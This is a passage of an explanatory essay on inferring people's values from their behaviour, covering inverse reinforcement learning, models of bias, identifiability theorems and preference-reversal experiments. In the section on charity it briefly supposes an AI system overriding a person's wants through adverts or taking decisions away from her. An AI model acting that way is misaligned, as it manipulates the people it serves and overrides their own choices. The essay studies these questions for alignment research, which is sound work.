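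Random noise can help for a similar reason. If the woman always took the better option, she would eat the crisps every evening whether eating was better by 0.1 or by 10. Because her choices vary, how often she eats them also shows the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a related result for people who decide without knowing all the facts. For example, competent doctors all do the same thing when a diagnosis is certain, but their decisions in doubtful cases show whether each is more afraid of missing an illness or of treating a healthy patient.

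This approach requires the right model of people's mistakes. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as if they made only random errors, the inferred rewards were sometimes less accurate than the observer's initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off for them to consider. An observer who assumes only random errors infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

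But the model did not have to be exact. In many cases an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did far better than one who assumed noise. There is also some room for error in the woman's case. Suppose a researcher knew only how often she takes the harmless crisps and how often she eats ordinary ones in the evening, and had to guess β. Any guess below two thirds would give the correct negative sign for u − c, but a guess of 0.8 would give the wrong one.

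Developers who train chatbots on human ratings face a version of the same problem. Some have fitted a single rationality parameter to all of a rater's feedback, and others have lowered it for questions that tend to bring out a bias. Horter and colleagues object that lowering it for a whole question also discounts the raters who avoided the bias, so they adjust it for each response instead.

### Learning the mistakes from data

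Choosing a kind of bias in advance is risky because a wrong choice can lead a program to infer the wrong values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work, but a program that accounted only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

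They therefore tried to learn both the rewards and the decision model from behaviour. Data alone cannot determine both, because other pairings of values and mistakes would explain the same behaviour. So they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

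They tested the idea on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, naive or sophisticated about temptation, or over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of these six types came with and without random noise, making twelve in all. A neural network learned how they planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The researchers scored each method by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

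| Simulated person | Network, noise assumed | Network, biases learned from known rewards | Exact planner, optimality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive about temptation | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Overconfident | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Naive, with noise | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

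Learning the biases beat assuming noise on average. But the network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues stress that this cost more than the learning gained: for people who chose without noise, an exact calculation did better even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. The last column also shows how fragile that calculation was, since it nearly failed for an overconfident person who chose noisily. (The grids are forgiving in one respect, because a program that finds the best square can simply go there and stay.)

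The version trained without any known rewards earned about 86% on average when its network started out as a model of an optimal planner, and about 3% when it did not. Nearly all of its success therefore depended on assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want.

Better learning methods have since removed much of the technical difficulty. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a decision model. Their method comes close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and on simulated robot tasks it infers goals from very poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations allow. They prove that with enough data the method approaches the best possible inference, as long as the people it is later applied to behave like those in the training examples.

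Those examples must pair behaviour with known rewards. That is easy when a researcher tells people which block a robot should pick up, or pays them by the point in a game. Nobody has a record of what people really want from their evenings, and a researcher who relied on the woman's own reports would have to decide whether to ask her in the afternoon or at nine o'clock. Her biases about food also probably differ from her biases in a game with known payoffs. Shah and colleagues themselves call the assumption of constant biases very strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

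When the rewards are known, researchers can study the biases on their own. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, look at what drivers fail to notice. A driver used to southern California may not notice ice, and an observer who assumes the driver notices everything could wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't mind skidding. The researchers' simulated drivers tend to notice the objects that matter most to their plan, but they also prefer to notice as few objects as possible and are biased towards or away from noticing each kind. Using 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers could estimate a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers mostly noticed parked cars whatever their bias. The most dangerous biases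 may therefore be the hardest to detect in ordinary behaviour.

Psychologists have identified many biases, but Ho and Griffiths note that it is hard to know which will operate in a new situation. They see more promise in *resource rationality*, the idea that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention, because this one principle could predict many different errors. Large datasets also help. Neural networks trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted people's decisions better than any existing theory, and a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with much less data. However, both models predict people's choices without identifying what they want.

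### Inferring some values from others

Even a perfect account of someone's mistakes would cover only the things they have had a chance to choose. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. An observer could infer this just from knowing that he values his health and believes that scorpions sting.

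He argues that machines could make the same kind of inference, going from one value to another as well as from behaviour to values. In his formula, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), with the sum running over the other outcomes x that o affects

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 1 to 0.4, so the vaccination has an impact of 0.6. If the injection itself is worth −0.1, because of a sore arm, its total value is 0.5. Given how she feels about flu and what she believes about the vaccine, a program can calculate this before she is vaccinated. It can also infer from her vaccination that she dislikes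 flu.

De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning may go wrong here by treating the vaccinated state as something Miriam finds rewarding. A single score for each outcome does not record that she wants one thing for the sake of another. The same distinction applies to the woman's crisps, which on the present-bias reading are worth 3 in themselves and have an impact of −4 through the bad night. Someone who knew this could predict that she would feel differently about the crisps if she were staying up all night anyway.

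Bayesian theory of mind supplies some of the tools for modelling people's mistakes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning applied to people who act on their own beliefs, which may be false. Researchers once had to specify by hand which beliefs and goals each problem involved. *Who Knows What* (2026) reviews newer systems, such as AutoToM, that automatically select these and the links between them.

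De Font-Reaulx's method extends to events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe, where there are no past choices to learn from. But it assumes that people's values follow from one another in this orderly way. He cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected value, but the brain could do this even if a person's values were quite inconsistent from one occasion to another. An error about a basic value would also spread to everything inferred from it.

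Laying out the links can show which values depend on a false belief. The woman wants the packet that promises half the fat only because she thinks it will help her eat less fat, so the promise stops influencing her once she learns the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do before the person finds out. His own example is a smoker who wrongly believes that cigarettes are nearly harmless and would not smoke otherwise. The machine could know exactly what the smoker wants now and what they would want if they were better informed, and still have to decide whether to fetch the cigarettes.

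## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone values

Present bias and projection bias fit the woman's choices equally well, yet eating the crisps is worth −1 to her if she has present bias and +1 if she has projection bias. Kőszegi and Rabin would look for a further observation about which the two theories make different predictions. People who hold the third view reply that some rival accounts of a person make the same predictions about everything the person could ever do. This is a problem of identification, meaning whether any amount of the available kind of data could in principle single out one answer. The prospects for identification are fairly good if the person's wants are the only unknown, worse if their beliefs and patience are unknown too, and worst if the observer does not know how the person makes decisions.

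### When only the wants are unknown

Suppose an observer knows that the woman follows softmax choice with a rationality parameter of 1, foresees how she will sleep and has no present bias. She eats the crisps on 73% of evenings, so eating has an advantage of 1 over leaving them. That 1 is a total, made up of the taste and the night that follows. These three sets of wants all produce it:

| Worth of the taste | Worth of the bad night | How often she eats ordinary crisps | How often she would eat crisps that do not disturb her sleep |
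|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | −4 | 73% | 99% |
| −3 | 4 | 73% | 5% |

In the last row she dislikes crisps and enjoys lying awake.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given softmax policy. With the rationality parameter at 1, they all have the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + h(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·h(s′), with the sum running over the possible next states s′

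Here π(a|s) is how likely the person is to take action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The function h gives each state a value, which the observer can choose freely. Each choice of h changes the rewards without changing the behaviour, much as a bottle deposit changes when people pay but not what the drink costs them in the end. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. In the table, h for the bad night is 0, −4 or 4, ignoring any discounting overnight.

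If h is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to r = ln π. Eating the crisps is then worth ln 0.73, or about −0.31, and leaving them is worth ln 0.27, or about −1.31. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, because it fits any softmax behaviour perfectly. It treats the woman as someone who never looks ahead, and it only restates how often she makes each choice.

Watching someone for longer in the same circumstances would not settle what they value. Suppose they face ten situations with two actions in each. There are 20 rewards to infer, but their behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, since the probability of one action fixes the probability of the other. Ten numbers therefore remain undetermined, one for each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rewards that depend on both state and action, however rich the data.

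Watching her in different circumstances can help a great deal, as the last column of the table suggests. If she eats the harmless crisps on 95% of evenings, the taste must be worth 3 and the bad night −2. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates for future rewards, determines the whole reward function up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, since adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

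According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not different enough for an observer to identify the rewards if the observer can reshape the rewards in one, reshape them differently in the other, and arrive at the same result. An observer would therefore learn nothing new from a second brand of crisps that disturbed her sleep just as much. Cao and colleagues add that if the environments differ only a little, small errors in the measured frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

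*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer can also combine observations of several people who want the same things but live in different environments. This suits robots better than people, who seldom have identical tastes, but according to the paper, observing one person whose circumstances change would also work. Real people do not follow the idealised softmax model, as the paper acknowledges, but its results hold for a wider family of similar models.

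Economists often have no second environment to study, so they assume that they know one reward in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers assumed that the reward for giving up on a story was zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may predict the wrong response to a change. But some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, so an economist does not always need to find the right one.

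The theorem about two environments also allows for the case where no reward function fits both records. Something similar happens when the woman orders crisps a day ahead. If the taste is worth 3 to her and the bad night −2, eating them is better by 1, and without present bias she would order them more than half the time. She orders them only 38% of the time. The observer can tell that something in the model is wrong, perhaps the assumption that she has no present bias, but can't tell from the mismatch what should replace it.

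### When beliefs and patience are also unknown

We can infer what the woman wants from what she does only if we also know what she believes. If the taste is worth 3, her evening choices show that the harm she assigns to a bad night, multiplied by how likely she thinks it is, equals 2. She may think a bad night is certain and put the harm at 2, or she may think the chance is one in four and put the harm at 8. If crisps in fact always disturb her sleep, then by her own valuation eating them leaves her better off by 1 in the first case and worse off by 5 in the second.

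Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers for rewards, beliefs and discounting in a problem with ten situations and two actions in each, even after the economist has fixed one reward per situation. Behaviour still supplies only 10 numbers. Economists usually fill the gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would be badly wrong for Sam and the wasabi. Economists can sometimes infer beliefs from known wants instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server's goal was to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to infer what players believed about their chances.

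When neither a person's wants nor their beliefs are known, almost any combination of the two can fit their behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical version of this idea and found that every system has at least one such explanation, though it may be trivial. For example, any system that behaves without randomness can be explained as believing that any other action would permanently ruin its chances of success. Under this explanation, the woman eats crisps at nine because she believes all her chances of success depend on it. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations are ever much use, but say that their framework cannot yet rank better explanations above worse ones.

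*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise extends the study of ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world. It focuses mainly on the practical question of which actions an AI system might still take when several such models fit the behaviour observed so far.

Patience causes trouble even when the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. The person divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Beforehand, joining and exercising looks worthwhile:

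−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is at the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person, who does not foresee this change, therefore joins but then goes home without exercising.

Another naive person with the same discounting might gain 1 from owning a membership, lose 1 by exercising and get no benefit afterwards. This person also joins and goes home. Even if both people choose with softmax noise, their choice frequencies are the same. But without any discounting, the person in the original example would do best to exercise, for a total of 13, while the other would still do best to join and go home. An observer could not tell from their behaviour in this gym what each would do with more patience.

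Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is very common. In nearly every environment where each episode must end, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different best plan for someone who discounts at a constant rate. The exception is a constant rate that matches the observed person's own discounting over the first step. The result concerns a single environment, so watching the same people in other environments could narrow the possibilities, as it did with the crisps.

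### When the way someone decides is unknown

So far the observer has known how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, removed that assumption. They call the decision model a *planner*. It takes in a reward function R and gives out a policy π, and it contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and lapses. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a person's behaviour if

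p(R) = π

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and has the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Watching the person further would therefore teach the observer nothing new.

They then prove that any reward function fits any policy. In their one-line proof, they pair the reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy π. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with either a love of crisps or a horror of them, provided that her planner ignores her reward function.

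Less extreme pairs fit too. Suppose she gives the bag away if she can do so at three in the afternoon, and eats the crisps if they are in front of her at nine. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-control problem | Taste is worth 3, a bad night −4 | She halves the value of anything that comes later | Getting the crisps out of the house |
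| The same problem reversed | Taste is worth −3, a bad night 4 | She reverses every value, then halves the value of anything that comes later | Keeping crisps within reach |
| Wants that depend on the situation | Giving the bag away is worth 1 at three, and eating is worth 1 at nine | She always does what is most rewarding at that moment | Nothing, since she already gets what she wants |
| No wants | Everything is worth 0 | She follows a fixed routine | Nothing, since no outcome is better for her than another |

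All four accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, and more evidence about what she does will not show which is right. If she turns out to eat harmless crisps too, an observer can add a reward for that to her situation-dependent wants, or add another step to her routine. The reversed account needs no adjustment, because reversing both the wants and the planning cancels out, so it always predicts the same behaviour as the self-control account.

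New environments helped before because the observer knew the planner and could calculate how each set of wants would lead someone to behave there. Without a known planner, the wants imply nothing about behaviour, so new environments no longer help.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no cautious policy lets an assistant do reasonably well whatever she wants, using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved about faulty reward signals. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy available. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

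The reason becomes clear when we compare a reward function with its exact opposite. For the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, any policy the assistant follows lies somewhere between those two. Its regret under that reward function is its distance from the best policy, and its regret under the opposite one is its distance from the worst. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more. For example, an assistant that buys crisps for half of the woman's evenings incurs half the maximum possible regret whether she wants them or not.

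The bound is the worst case for an observer who rules nothing out. A real assistant would presumably give the reversed account very little weight, but it would need a reason other than her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, seems to suit the table well. A list of separate wants for every situation looks contrived, while a self-control problem explains many choices at once.

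Armstrong and Mindermann tested this hope using the most general measure of simplicity they knew, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They considered three degenerate pairs that anyone can build from a policy:

- a planner that always gives out π, with zero reward for everything
- a planner that takes whatever is most rewarding now, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else
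- a planner that takes whatever is least rewarding now, with the rewards of the previous pair made negative

Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so any pair that explains the woman's behaviour contains enough information to generate it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines of code to write any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

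The shortest program for predicting her may have to include something like a self-control problem, with one number for taste and another for tiredness. But the pair with no wants can include the same calculation, with the same numbers, in its routine. A preference for short programs therefore gives us no reason to call one part of the calculation her wants rather than another.

The same argument applies to reversing both the planner and the reward function. Reversing them takes very little extra code, so the sensible account and its opposite are about equally simple.

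Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs of both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short to write. They need this assumption because the length of a program depends on the language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true account of the woman is a single character. Nobody has fully defined a reasonable language, but this is a general problem for the theory, and the assumption seems mild.

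They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible account would have to specify every bias in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influence what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on judgements about rationality that vary between people. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. Finally, thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple recipe for it.

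These arguments are plausible but not conclusive, and past failure to find a recipe is weak evidence that none exists. But the main result doesn't depend on them. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong accounts. If it is false, the sensible account is among the simplest, but so are its opposite and the account on which the person wants nothing, so simplicity still gives no reason to choose between them.

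Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards also fails, because one of the two is already trivial in each degenerate pair. Someone could get around a requirement that the planner and the rewards be equally complex by dividing the routine between them.

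### How people manage it

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. A friend who heard about the woman's evenings would not suggest that she likes having insomnia. If the impossibility result is right, how does the friend rule that out?

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the result applies to people as well, so people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Tests by Shah and colleagues show that a single assumption can matter a great deal. When the rewards were not known, their network earned almost no reward unless it began as a model of an optimal planner.

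Philosophers of language faced a similar problem. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. What a speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so an interpreter who allowed any beliefs could give the words any meaning. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, which requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. David Lewis extended the problem to desires. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis thought the interpreter should represent Karl as broadly rational, and as believing and wanting roughly what would make sense for someone with Karl's history.

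Charity rules out two of the accounts in the table, the reversed one because hardly anyone would want a bad night, and the one with no wants because it doesn't make sense of her as a person. Choosing between the other two is harder. If we are charitable about her rationality, we will favour the account on which her wants depend on the situation, since she then gets what she wants every time. If we are charitable about the wants themselves, we will favour a self-control problem, because liking the taste and disliking a bad night are ordinary wants, while a want that switches at some point between three and nine is peculiar. This choice matters most in practice, because only the self-control account gives a friend any reason to help her get rid of the crisps.

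Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the woman had a true reward function and the observer needed extra assumptions, such as charity, to find it, whereas Davidson and Lewis treat charity as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. On their view, a pattern so contrary to her life would not count as her desires, so the reversed account is not a rival hypothesis that the evidence has failed to exclude. This makes the impossibility result less alarming as a form of scepticism, but it is little help to a programmer, who still has to put charity into a form that a machine can apply, perhaps by drawing on knowledge learned from human writing.

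The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising system gets the woman to buy far more crisps. Her behaviour fits two accounts: the adverts gave her new wants, which she now satisfies rationally, or her wants are the same and the adverts got her to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* someone's rewards as putting the person in situations where they do much worse than they could by their own standard. They show that a machine may choose to override someone's rewards even if it thinks the "new wants" account is unlikely, because it can pick a new want that is very easy to satisfy. Their definition is also awkward because it has no neutral starting point. A machine that leaves an imperfect person alone counts as overriding their rewards, and a machine devoted to the woman's rewards would have reason to take decisions away from her.

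### Evidence from speech and from the brain

An obvious suggestion is to ask the woman. She has said that on reflection she would rather not eat the crisps, but the table does not include this statement.

Speech is also behaviour, though, so a complete policy already includes how the woman would answer any question. On the reversed account she reports the opposite of what she wants, and on the account with no wants her answer is another step in the routine. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states the general limit for systems that learn about a person from a passive record. If two possible worlds produce the same record but the person prefers different actions in each, any procedure that relies on the record alone has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them, because it gives the same answers in both. A longer record of the same kind does not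 lower that minimum.

The paper also notes that direct and reliable statements of preference, experiments on the person, or good reasons to exclude some of the possible worlds can overcome this limit. Calling her statements reliable assumes something about how her words relate to her wants, but it assumes much less than a full theory of her biases would, and most people would grant it for a sincere answer to a simple question. Even a sincere answer may not settle the question about the crisps, though, because it could depend on when somebody asks her.

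Schwarzer and colleagues add the missing assumption differently. They treat behaviour as a sign of what people want, whether or not it is an attempt to get it, so pointing at a cup can be as informative as reaching for it. Their method avoids the impossibility result only because its training examples come with known goals, which behaviour alone does not provide.

Evidence from inside the brain falls outside the theorem, which covers only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, so whoever has the better hand wins the money. If she wants the money, she may have estimated from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who could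 read the calculation in her brain would know which one she had made.

They could read it if the program had accurately named variables, such as "cards" and "chance of winning", but brains have no such labels. A neuroscientist might find one process that tracks the woman's craving and another that tracks her enjoyment, and would still need a further reason to say that one of them represents what she values. Lewis allowed his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, presumably including those about his brain, and still thought that principles such as charity were needed.

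So brain evidence could rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot. If the woman's brain calculated the costs of lost sleep and then gave them half weight, it would be odd to insist that she was following a fixed routine. The evidence would not settle whether the half weight was a mistake.

### Unlimited data and computation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a more practical route in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do or say after any sequence of observations. Its task is only to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, in any reasonable form. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

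He argues that a machine can do a task as well as an expert by imitating the expert, but to do it better, it has to separate the expert's mistakes from the behaviour worth keeping. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of the expert only allows perfect imitation, because it doesn't identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The main difficulty is therefore modelling the mistakes, and the models of mistakes in use when he wrote were very simple, mostly amounting to random noise.

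Christiano claims less than Armstrong and Mindermann do, and he offers an argument rather than a proof. He argues that nobody has written down the right assumptions, and that doing so is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He does not argue that it is impossible, or that every account of a person is equally good. He also accepts that simple models of error work well in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, which fits the success of Google Maps. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread much further.

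Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that a complete model of how preferences produce behaviour is achievable. They say such a model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so in practice a decision model will always be somewhat wrong. That would be tolerable if slightly wrong models gave only slightly wrong values, but whether they do is a separate question from whether the values are identifiable.

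One reader of Christiano's post suggested that where a person's preference is unclear, a machine could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves. This seems sensible for the crisps, since the machine would then neither hide the bag nor refill it by default. But the woman who gives the bag away at three is using her ability to choose in order to limit what she can choose at nine, so the rule does not determine which of her choices to protect.

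Christiano also considers whether science might find the right model of mistakes by discovering what the brain is trying to achieve. He thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. Progress in cognitive science might still solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was never well defined.

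## The view that there is no single ranking to recover

The fourth view starts from Christiano's suspicion that the question of what someone really wants might be badly defined. On this view, the woman may have no ranking of eating the crisps against leaving them until an occasion calls for one. The reasons that then come to mind may favour giving the bag away at three and opening it at nine, and neither answer would be a distorted version of a preference she had all along. Researchers who try to correct for her mistakes, and critics who doubt that behaviour can identify them, usually assume that she already ranks one option above the other.

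### Preferences that change with the question

The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets with about the same average payoff. One was safer, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a larger but less likely win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other, although anyone who prefers a bet should also price it higher.

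| Students | Stakes | Type of price | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 51% | 12% |
| 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 53% | 39% |
| 14 | Real money | Lowest selling price | 57% | 30% |

In the largest experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet of a pair every time they had earlier chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study at a Las Vegas casino, using bets that were each worth nine chips on average. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that 87% of the people who chose the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

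A student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 all three times he was asked. Yet he had priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone like this can lose points without playing either bet. If he starts with the long shot, he swaps it for the near-certain bet, which he prefers, sells that for 400 points, then buys the long shot back for 550, which leaves him with the same bet and 150 fewer points.

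According to Slovic, each question draws attention to different features of a bet. People who name a price in dollars start from the dollars they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. When a later experiment replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to price, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

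Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. He borrows a comparison with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are mostly like the third umpire's pitches.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and still found reversals after controlling for them. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. We cannot tell from these experiments whether the traders discovered what they had preferred from the start or settled on a consistent policy because inconsistency was expensive, much as someone with no favourite brand might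 pick one to save time.

### How much of the conflict is noise

People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so their choices and prices would sometimes conflict even if their preferences never changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that answers may vary more in one task than in the other. For example, if a gamble is worth $18 to someone and her pricing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3, she will price it below $15 about 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is $6 when she chooses between the gamble and a sure $15, she will take the sure $15 about 31% of the time. She would seem more cautious when choosing than when pricing, even though the gamble is worth $18 to her in both tasks.

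Stable preferences therefore do not imply that the two percentages will be equal. Even on the strictest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues consider, they imply only that both will fall on the same side of 50%. The researchers applied this test to 323 earlier experiments and 424 recent ones. In most of them people looked more cautious when choosing, as psychologists had found, but 80 to 90% of the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences. (In the three experiments of 1971, the percentages fall on opposite sides of 50%, though 51% is only just on the other side.)

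But this test isn't very sensitive, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. The recent experiments had recorded choices and prices from the same people, so the researchers could also run a much more sensitive test that compares the average preference behind each. They divided the data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when pricing in the other half. The more sensitive test assumes that tastes and errors follow bell curves, but the prices people gave were visibly lopsided, so some of the rejections may be due to this assumption rather than unstable preferences.

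Noise is also a poor explanation for some details of the original experiments. For it to explain the first row of the table, most of the students would have had to prefer the riskier bet and choose almost at random. Yet they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 out of 4 on average, and their ratings were no lower when they reversed themselves than when they didn't.

The new analysis shows that a gap between people's choices and prices does not by itself mean they have no preferences. It also suggests that people bring real but loose leanings to each question, though the question also influences their answers. Those who valued gambles more than others did when pricing them tended to do so when choosing too. The correlation was at least 0.3 to 0.4 in a typical group, which is comparable to the stability of personality traits over time.

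### The search for an inner rational agent

If the way a question is asked regularly affects the answer, that effect might be one more bias to subtract. Hausman calls this correction "preference purification", meaning that an economist reconstructs what someone would prefer if nothing had distorted their reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method models each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

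One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were first given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for, wanted $7.12. Both groups faced the same decision, since everyone would go home with either a mug or money. Already holding a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the answers seem inconsistent. But an economist can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

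Infante and colleagues base their main argument on a cafeteria example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices. Sunstein and Thaler want the cafeteria's manager to display the food in the way that makes customers better off by their own judgement. They define that judgement as what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They then ask whether the position of the cake would still affect Joe if he had all the abilities on Sunstein and Thaler's list, a version of him they call SuperReasoner.

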